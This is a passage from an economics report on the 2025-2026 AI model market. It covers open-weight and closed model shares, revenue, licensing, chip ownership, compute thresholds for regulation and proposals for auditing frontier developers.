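| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 16% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | 34% at most |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | 10% at most |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |

From April to June, open-weight models almost tripled their share of Vercel's tokens but received less than 4% of spending. Their share of spending rose noticeably in July because two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were good enough that customers chose them for long agent tasks at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Usage kept growing, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August.

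Vercel calculates spending on every request at the developer's list price, without subtracting discounts. It also counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models and probably makes the open-weight share too low.

### Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below plan for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

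The two figures are not directly comparable because the companies count revenue differently. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that when a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI counts only its share of certain partner sales. In September OpenAI gave investors a figure of $70 billion, calculated using Anthropic's method, so the gap is closer to $11 billion than to $31 billion.

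Either way, these sales are far larger than those passing through OpenRouter. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and late August. Open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter in the same months, so their rise did not stop the leaders from growing. Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's executives had to reassure investors about the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, and OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, but neither shows that customers were leaving for open-weight models.

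### Why customers pay more

The most obvious reason is that closed models are better at hard tasks, where a mistake can cost far more than the tokens. Suppose a programming task costs $15 with a closed model and $6 with an open-weight model, and each failure costs an hour of an engineer's time, worth $90. The open-weight model is then the better buy only if its failure rate is less than 10 percentage points higher than the closed model's. For sorting emails, where a failure costs almost nothing, the choice depends almost entirely on the price of the tokens.

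Vercel's customers appear to choose in this way. In July, DeepSeek accounted for nearly a third of the tokens that coding agents used, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Across all kinds of work, Anthropic received 65% of spending on 30% of tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times everyone else's. Its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the average on Vercel, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the average. Customers who want very cheap tokens therefore have to use another company's models, and many do so for their easy tasks.

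Trust also matters. Nagle and Yue mention that customers can sue a large supplier when things go wrong, and that managers seldom get into trouble for choosing a famous brand. Some customers worry about models from China, as do the chairs of two US House committees in a November 2026 report. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't send its data anywhere, but Nagle has met companies that mistakenly believe using such a model exposes their data. Better information could correct that belief, but companies would still lack a supplier to sue.

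Switching costs are the most disputed reason. Companies adapt their instructions and software to one model and have to redo that work if they leave. PitchBook's investor analysis *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 54% of enterprise coding. It argues that Claude Code is so embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures that swapping the model would not dislodge it. On this view, a lead on benchmarks fades within six to twelve months, but switching costs remain.

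Vercel's data suggest that switching is easy, at least for its own customers, who can change models by editing one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5 under export controls was a rough natural experiment. When the model came back on 1 July, its daily usage returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. If customers had been locked in, the old ones should have returned. It seems more likely that many teams wanted the strongest model available and would have switched to another just as readily.

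However, companies that route their requests through Vercel or OpenRouter have chosen a service designed for switching. A bank that has spent a year getting Claude Code through its compliance review probably behaves more as PitchBook describes. This difference affects how long the premium can last. An open-weight model that catches up can take customers within weeks if they are paying for quality, but it may take years if they are paying to avoid the trouble of moving.

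### Concentration among open-weight developers

Even if open-weight models win more of the market, the winners could be few. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old from most analyses, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

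One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of developers' squared market shares. If five developers have 20% each, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one has half the market and five have 10% each, it is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.3. A monopoly has an index of 1.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply, as volunteers and small groups built thousands of variations on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and developers outside the top twenty came to make up more than half of downloads. In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of downloads in the year to August, and China's share, at 17.1%, passed the United States' 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that power spreads after each technical breakthrough and then concentrates among the leaders of the next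 wave, though two waves are limited evidence for a cycle.

Downloads also don't measure the part of the market that competes with Claude very well. A host that downloads Kimi K3 once can serve a million people, while a hobbyist can download a model and never open it. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, roughly a seven-thousandth as many as K3, so most downloads are of small models for narrow tasks. Organisations that repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers account for over a fifth of recent downloads, so credit for downloads is spread more widely than the ability to train models.

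Aubakirova and colleagues report that two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024, but that a year later no open-weight model handled more than about a quarter. Open-weight use is more concentrated in Vercel's figures for July 2026, where DeepSeek handled about 70% of open-weight tokens and a quarter of all tokens. The leader also changes often. According to Tunguz, MiniMax, Kimi, Qwen, Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek have repeatedly changed places in OpenRouter's ranking since late 2025.

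Concentration among open-weight developers affects prices less than concentration among closed ones, because other hosts can sell the same weights. It matters more for the supply of future models. If DeepSeek or Alibaba stopped publishing weights, everyone could keep the old ones, but few other developers could provide replacements.

### Who owns the chips

Chips are a rival input, so their ownership limits how far published weights can spread control. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, a gap that downloading weights cannot close.

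The commitments have grown since then. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion averages about $108 billion a year over the four years and two months after October 2026, a third more than Anthropic's current annualised sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. Much of this spending does not depend on sales. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that when Reuters put Anthropic's obligations at $518 billion, about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

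Anthropic rents much of this computing power from companies with interests of their own. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Google sells competing models, and both Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own customers and keep a cut. A company that owns chips can earn money whichever developer wins, and Peterson adds that some investors in AI developers also supply them with computing, so they may profit from selling chip time as well as from their shares.

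Open-weight models don't much change who earns the money and owns the computing power. A customer who switches from Claude to Kimi K3 on an American host stops paying Anthropic, but some of what the customer pays still goes to a data centre owner, possibly the same one as before.

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open weights, but China is short of the best chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites. It is a better guide to the largest training run a developer could carry out in one place than to how many customers Chinese companies can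 serve, since they can spread that work over many sites or rent chips abroad. Foreign hosts can also run Chinese weights on their own chips, so a shortage in China limits the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

### Whether models become a commodity

A commodity is a product that customers buy on price because one supplier's version is as good as another's. The idea that AI models would become commodities spread in May 2023 with a leaked Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". If the idea is right, developers will earn little more than the cost of chips, as the hosts of open-weight models do.

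Prices and market shares give some support to the case for diffusion. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The paper also estimates that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. But neither estimate measures profits. Prices can fall because chips and software improve, with margins unchanged, and five firms can still charge well above cost if their products differ.

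Investors are betting that the leading developers will avoid this fate. Peterson works out how much OpenAI would have to sell to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The calculation adds up ten years of free cash flow (the money left after costs, taxes and investment), then the value of everything after year ten, with later money counting for less. Suppose investors want a 15% annual return, OpenAI eventually keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales, and its cash flow grows 2% a year after year ten. Sales must then reach $1.32 trillion in year ten, which leaves $330 billion in cash. The value today of the years that follow is

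($330 billion × 1.02) / (0.15 − 0.02) / 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $640 billion

About three quarters of the valuation therefore depends on profits more than ten years away. With a required return of 10% and a margin of 40%, OpenAI would need only $347 billion of revenue in year ten. If competition held the margin at 5% and investors still wanted a 15% return, OpenAI would need more than five times the $1.32 trillion.

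Peterson treats the valuation as a target and does not claim that investors made this calculation. They may expect other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps discover, or shares in businesses that use the models. A developer with such income could profit even if access to its models became cheap, but it would have to share the gains with drug companies and others that own factories, patents and sales networks.

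The strongest evidence against the commodity view is Anthropic's price premium on Vercel. Its average token price rose from 3.4 times that of other developers in June to 4.4 times in July, while open-weight models gained tokens. Vercel concludes that developers are competing on price "in the part of the market with the least money in it". However, some of the increase comes from changes in which models customers use. When they send more cheap work to DeepSeek, the average price across developers other than Anthropic falls, so Anthropic's premium grows even if Anthropic changes nothing. Fable 5's return also raised Anthropic's average.

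The market therefore seems to have split as Sutton's comparison of industries would suggest, into a cheap tier where customers choose by price and an expensive tier where they choose by quality. It is unclear whether tasks are moving to the cheap tier faster than new ones enter the expensive tier. Customers have started to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for agent work that only closed models used to do. The price customers pay for the same agent task, tracked monthly as new open-weight models learn to do it, would be a better measure than the average premium. If that price falls to the cost of the chips within months and customers have nothing harder to buy, the commodity view will be right about developers' profits, whatever happens to their share of tokens.

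## Why developers release or withhold their weights

Model weights spread only when their owner publishes them or loses control of them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of first charging for it. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not release the weights. Meta withheld a model in April 2026 and published a later version in October. Copying costs almost nothing in each case, so the difference must come from what each developer expects to gain or lose.

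### Choosing a price and a level of openness

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues assume that a developer chooses its openness and its price together. Their analysis includes a developer that is first to market, a customer that builds an application on that developer's model (as the code editor Cursor does), and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, from documentation and tools to downloadable weights, so it comes in degrees.

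In the first period the developer sets a fee w₁ per unit of use and a level of openness η₁ (eta), between zero and some maximum. The customer earns θ (theta) for each unit its own users consume, and decides how much effort Q₁ to put into adapting the model. Users consume in proportion to that effort, so Q₁ also measures use. Adapting the model costs the customer

cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

where c sets the general level of costs. The most profitable effort is then

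Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

which rises if the developer opens up or cuts its fee.

In the second period the rival offers its model at a low fee, and the first developer has to match that fee to have any chance of keeping the customer. If the customer switches, its adaptation costs are lower by a factor of 1 + η₁, because some of the tools and configurations that the first developer published also work with the rival's model. If it stays, they are lower by a factor of 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much a customer learns about one particular model by using it. The customer therefore stays if

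kQ₁ ≥ η₁

It stays if its own experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival.

Three strategies follow. Under Harvest, the developer charges a high fee, is fully open and accepts that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it also charges a high fee but is only as open as it can be without losing the customer. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The developer can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the customer.

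Xu and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give these profits for the developer over both periods:

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | **8.05** | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

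When customers learn little that is specific to the model, the developer can't keep them cheaply, so it chooses high openness and earns what it can. Once this learning, k, reaches about 0.19, keeping customers becomes worthwhile and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. At about 0.24, the developer cuts its fee by four fifths and openness jumps above 1.1. High openness can therefore mean either that a developer has given up on keeping its customers or that it is confident of keeping them, and the fee helps to distinguish the two.

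The economic model fits documentation and tools better than it fits weights. It assumes that the developer sets the price of its AI model no matter how open it is, and its reference case is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells access to them on its own cloud. But if anyone may run the weights, other hosts can undercut the developer. Harvest combines full openness with a high fee, which a developer that publishes its weights without conditions would struggle to charge.

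### When compulsory openness lowers welfare

Xu and colleagues also consider a law that requires every developer to be as open as possible. A developer that would have chosen Harvest behaves as before. If it would have chosen Defend, the law raises welfare, because the fee stays the same while adaptation gets cheaper in both periods.

The requirement can backfire when the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate. Full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer loses the customer even at the low fee, so it has no reason to charge that fee. With k at 0.26 in the same example, the developer raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 even though the model is more open. Second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Welfare, which combines the profits of both developers and the customer with the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues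 call this an openness trap.

In this example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the model covers, and the loss never exceeds 9%. Above that range, a developer charging the low fee could keep its customer even at full openness. The trap can also disappear if customers can take their experience with them to a rival's model, or if the published material is less useful to rivals. The welfare figure leaves out any safety benefits of disclosure and the cost of complying.

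Researchers could measure how much experience transfers between models. Xu and colleagues suggest giving application teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then timing them on new tasks with that model and with a competitor's. Vercel's data on how easily teams change models suggest that a lot of experience transfers, at least among customers who use a service designed for switching. The trap looks unlikely for these customers, but more plausible for a company that has built its procedures around one model.

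### Giving away one product to sell another

In this economic model, a developer earns money only from fees for its AI model, but many companies that publish weights earn most of their money elsewhere. Economists call products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. A company that sells ink gains when printers get cheaper. Lambert lists this among the reasons for supporting open models, because big companies want the complements of their own products to become cheap commodities.

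Suppose a cloud company earns 50 cents from chip time on every million tokens it processes. If it spends $500 million training a model and gives the weights away, it breaks even once the model has brought in 1,000 trillion extra tokens to process. A developer that owns no chips and collects no royalty would earn nothing when other companies serve those tokens. The cloud company's model has to attract work to its data centres, but it doesn't have to be the best available.

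Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate how much other motives matter, using data from Hugging Face and the documentation of open models. In preliminary results, the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to long-term benefits, which arise when outside developers adapt an open model and its owner learns from their work, making the next version better and attracting more developers.

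However, their method infers long-term value by assuming that developers choose the level of openness that serves them best. If a company published weights to please a government, to recruit researchers or by mistake, the estimate could count that as long-term value. The result is therefore stronger evidence that immediate revenue can't explain open releases than that learning from outsiders explains them.

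### Followers that publish and leaders that hold back

Meta's LLaMA weights spread widely after they were leaked on 4chan in March 2023. "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI," a Google memo leaked two months later, argued that outsiders building on LLaMA were catching up quickly and cheaply, and that Meta gained the most because their improvements worked with its own model designs. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

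Meta made its money from advertising, not from selling access to a model, so it gave up little revenue by publishing its weights. Jamison and Yu report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the main aim as gaining market share and building an ecosystem around Meta. The leak of the first LLaMA weights may have made it easier to publish Llama 2, but Meta might have done so anyway. The Google memo arguing for open models was one employee's opinion, and Google did not follow it for its strongest models. The company publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and sells access to Gemini.

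DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April, MiniMax-M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July. DeepSeek's fame had shown little-known developers that publishing a strong model could win attention worldwide. Such companies also have few customers to lose. In Xu and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the rival always opens up completely because the game ends before it has customers to defend.

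The order of events doesn't prove that R1 caused the later releases. DeepSeek had been publishing weights since at least May 2024 and Alibaba had published Qwen2.5 that September, so some of these companies would probably have kept releasing weights anyway.

OpenAI joined them on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but kept its flagship models closed. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models gave developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. It was about eight months behind the closed frontier, so it took few sales from OpenAI's best products. OpenAI still didn't favour openness in general. In July 2026 Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism" (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

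Meta moved toward withholding its weights and then partly reversed. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service, without publishing the weights. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of the model according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two Apple desktop computers. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

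Meta, Google and OpenAI have therefore all published models weaker than their best. This attracts outside developers at little cost, because customers who want the strongest model still have to pay. But Meta had several possible reasons to change course, all consistent with the dates. Chinese models had gained users since April, American companies wanted a domestic open model, and Muse Wonder gave Meta something better to sell.

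Alibaba seems to have become more closed as it grew. Alderson observes in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a blog post written before Muse Spark Open came out, that Alibaba increasingly offers new models through its paid service first, and some versions only there. The post doesn't list the models, and Alibaba was still publishing the weights of smaller models in April 2026, so this is weak evidence for a change of policy. Such a change would fit the Defend strategy, though. According to a Hugging Face report that Xu and colleagues cite, developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. With so many developers experienced in using Qwen, Alibaba has more to protect than it did when nobody used it.

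### A developer short of chips and one that sells them

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Demand over the first 48 hours far exceeded its forecasts, and on 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, an article in China's state-owned *Global Times*, quote the company as saying it was reserving all its available computing resources for existing subscribers. Moonshot still published the weights later that month, which allowed other companies to sell the same model.

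Publishing weights can make sense for a developer that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants its model. Suppose Moonshot has enough chips for 100 customers and 300 want the model. If other hosts serve the remaining 200, Moonshot loses money only if the competition forces it to charge its own 100 less. In return, more people build on Kimi, and some of them may pay Moonshot for the next version. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, describes publishing weights as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He adds that US export controls on advanced chips make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers but do not fully explain why they do it.

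The shortage can't have prompted the decision. Moonshot had promised on launch day to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and it had published earlier Kimi models too. Moonshot may have expected to run short, but the episode shows only that a developer facing a shortage gives up little by publishing. Publishing didn't make K3 cheap either. It cost roughly $12 per million tokens, about as much as Anthropic's mid-priced models. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was a third cheaper. Competition from other hosts could explain the cut, but so could competition from better closed models.

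Amazon, by contrast, has plenty of chips and wants people to use them. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for programming and other long tasks, along with its weights. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written to run the model. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money from running it. Amazon designs its own processors and develops Ergo alongside them, so the model could be especially attractive on Amazon's own cloud, where it already writes more than 400 tokens a second. A new chip system raises that to up to 2,200, and Amazon plans to use the system for other companies' models too.

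Amazon had another reason. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of its cloud business, told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organization. Customers who distrust Chinese models but don't want to pay Anthropic or OpenAI prices can now run Ergo on chips rented from Amazon.

Amazon also sells access to Claude and keeps a share of the revenue, so it would lose something if Ergo replaced Claude. Its own tests suggest that Ergo won't do so for the hardest work. Amazon (2026) reports success rates on private software tasks from its own businesses:

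| Model | Weights | Software tasks | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8% | 44.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 65.4% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 28.1% | 1.2% |

Ergo's lead over Kimi comes from tests that Amazon designed and ran. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on the independent Artificial Analysis index and Ergo 38. Even Amazon's own figures put Ergo far behind the closed models on long tasks, so Amazon can use it to win low-priced work without giving up much of its income from Claude. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) quotes an Amazon executive, Peter DeSantis, promising that the low price is not a promotion. Ergo is only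 days old, and Amazon's commitment to open weights will be clearer when we see whether it publishes a model that could compete with Claude.

### Licences that charge only large hosts

Many developers now publish their weights with conditions, which is a middle position between open and closed. Anyone can download the files, but some companies need a separate agreement to use them. Lambert's lecture and Cornelißen's article give these terms:

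| Model | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | Keep the MIT licence notice |
| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Keep the Apache 2.0 notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Agreement for hosts with revenue above $20 million a year; products with over 100 million users or $20 million a month must display the name "Kimi K3" |
| Muse Spark Open | Agreement for hosts above $20 million; "Built with Muse" label; rules on acceptable use |
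| MiniMax M3 | Agreement above $20 million a year; rules on acceptable use |
| Amazon Ergo | Agreement for hosts above $20 million in twelve months; rules on acceptable use |

Cornelißen explains that Ergo's threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue, not just its revenue from Ergo. The threshold applies only to companies that sell access to the model. A software company of any size can therefore build Ergo into its own customer-support chat without paying Amazon, but Google would need Amazon's agreement to offer Ergo on its cloud. The weights are free for nearly everyone except the companies best able to compete with Amazon in selling access to them.

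A threshold of this kind lets a developer charge different customers different prices. Students, start-ups and companies that run the model for themselves pay nothing, and they adapt the model, write tools for it and recommend it to others. The developer charges large hosts because they would otherwise undercut it. This restores some of the control over price that Xu and colleagues assume.

But a royalty would have to be very high to pay for a frontier model. If a training run costs $5 billion and other hosts sell all one billion units, the developer needs a royalty of $5 per unit. If each unit also costs $1 to serve, the hosts would have to charge at least $6, as much as a single closed developer. A royalty of $1 would cover only a fifth of the training cost. Revenue thresholds can therefore supplement a developer's other income, but they can't replace it unless customers pay nearly as much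 as they would for a closed model.

The terms may also be hard to enforce. Courts have not tested most of them, and Lambert thinks that the rules on displaying a model's name have mostly had no effect. Ergo's licence forbids users to bypass its safeguards, but the day after its release Cornelißen found versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards bypassed. A large American cloud company will probably comply because it has a reputation to protect and assets that a court could reach, but a small host in another country might not.

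Some licences have become stricter and others more permissive. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had no revenue threshold, but GLM-5.3 added one in August. Kimi K2.6 had only the rule on displaying its name, and K3 added the $20 million threshold for hosts. But Google dropped its restrictive terms when it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek's licences have also become more permissive. Ergo's licence doesn't address whether people may train other models on its outputs, the practice that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and others of abusing.

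### Whether open releases would continue

Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which force pharmaceutical companies to cut the price of older medicines and earn their profits from newer ones. On this view, customers benefit even if they never use an open model, because a closed developer that raised its prices fivefold would lose many of them. Alderson fears that this protection is disappearing as training costs rise and developers merge or stop publishing their weights, and cites China's consolidation of its railway manufacturers as a precedent.

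Funding is the most obvious weakness of releasing weights. If Jamison and Yu are right that openness costs more than it earns at first, open developers need investors who are willing to wait. A developer that ran short of money would need revenue immediately and might withhold the weights of its next model.

Xu and colleagues' model implies the opposite. They don't consider a developer that cares only half as much about the second period as about the first. For such a developer in their example, with k at 0.25, Dominate is worth 5.8, Defend 6.6 and Harvest still 7.8, so an impatient developer opens up completely. The results differ because openness raises immediate income in Xu and colleagues' model and lowers it in Jamison and Yu's. Jamison and Yu's assumption is more realistic when a developer publishes weights and any host can sell the model. Developers that depend on outside investors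 are therefore the most likely to stop publishing when money gets tight, while Amazon could continue for as long as Ergo brings enough business to its data centres.

Governments also influence these decisions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Political approval makes publishing safer for a Chinese company, but it does not pay for training, and the government could withdraw it if it came to see strong models as military assets. If the United States relaxed its export controls, Moonshot could buy enough chips to serve its customers itself and would have less reason to let others do so. If the United States banned Chinese weights, as some in Washington favour, Chinese developers would lose American users and part of the benefit of publishing.

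Policies meant to encourage the use of AI can also change how open developers are. Xu and colleagues examine a subsidy that pays part of the customer's fee. A small subsidy can move a developer from Defend to Harvest, and so to full openness, but it can also move one from Dominate to Defend. In an example of the second move, a subsidy of 0.5 leads the developer to become less open and raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8.

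Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi, which found that a developer's incentive to publish a model may weaken as the model approaches the frontier. Meta, Google and OpenAI fit this pattern, since none of them publishes its best model. Moonshot is the main exception, because it published K3.1 Pro when the model was only about two months behind the closed frontier. But Moonshot still lacked the chips and customer base of its American competitors, so it had less to lose. A better test will come if a Chinese developer takes the lead while it has enough computing power to serve everyone who wants its model.

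More companies publish weights now than a year ago, and their reasons are more varied. Fried lists Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection among the American ones. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, so it gains when more people run models on them. A single event, such as a policy change in Beijing, is therefore unlikely to stop all open releases at once. It could still stop the best ones, because the strongest open-weight models come mostly from China. On Amazon's software tasks, Muse Spark Open solved fewer than half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

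If all of these companies stopped releasing weights, the models already released would soon fall further behind the best closed models. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, and at the closed models' recent rate of improvement it would grow to about 22 points after a year without new open releases.

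## Oversight when a few firms hold the best models

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, a government with authority over the developer can make it alter or withdraw the model, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 through export controls in June 2026. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K3 once people had downloaded its weights.

Having few developers also makes oversight easier, because auditors could get to know each one well. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a House draft from 4 June that would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that a stand-alone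 bill in July also proposed audits and added transparency reports.

### Finding a training run by its chips

Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. To finish 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. The chip seller, the data centre's owner and the electricity company would all know about a site of that size.

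Lawmakers have used training compute to decide whom to regulate. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

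Crossing these thresholds costs little by the standards of the leading developers. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges for an H100, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, excluding staff and experiments. The thresholds also miss capable models that developers trained efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice as much compute as the European threshold, while training gpt-oss-20b, which scores higher, took one eighteenth of the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling 4.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 18 months.

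A compute threshold works well for identifying the companies that will reach a new capability first, but not for finding everyone who has it two years later, so it suits a concentrated industry. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more small companies every year, so legislators have to keep raising it if they want to regulate only the frontier.

### Amodei's plan for the companies at the frontier

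By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. According to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for American legislation. He rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

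*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists five principles for regulating AI. The first is that a company should assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and should disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use after a defined administrative process. Resident evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, so they could check whether safety practices work as the company describes. A waiting period would limit how quickly a new model could help build its successor, and a final principle would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

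Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun working with resident evaluators and has adopted a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it kept the rule throughout. These are medians from very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

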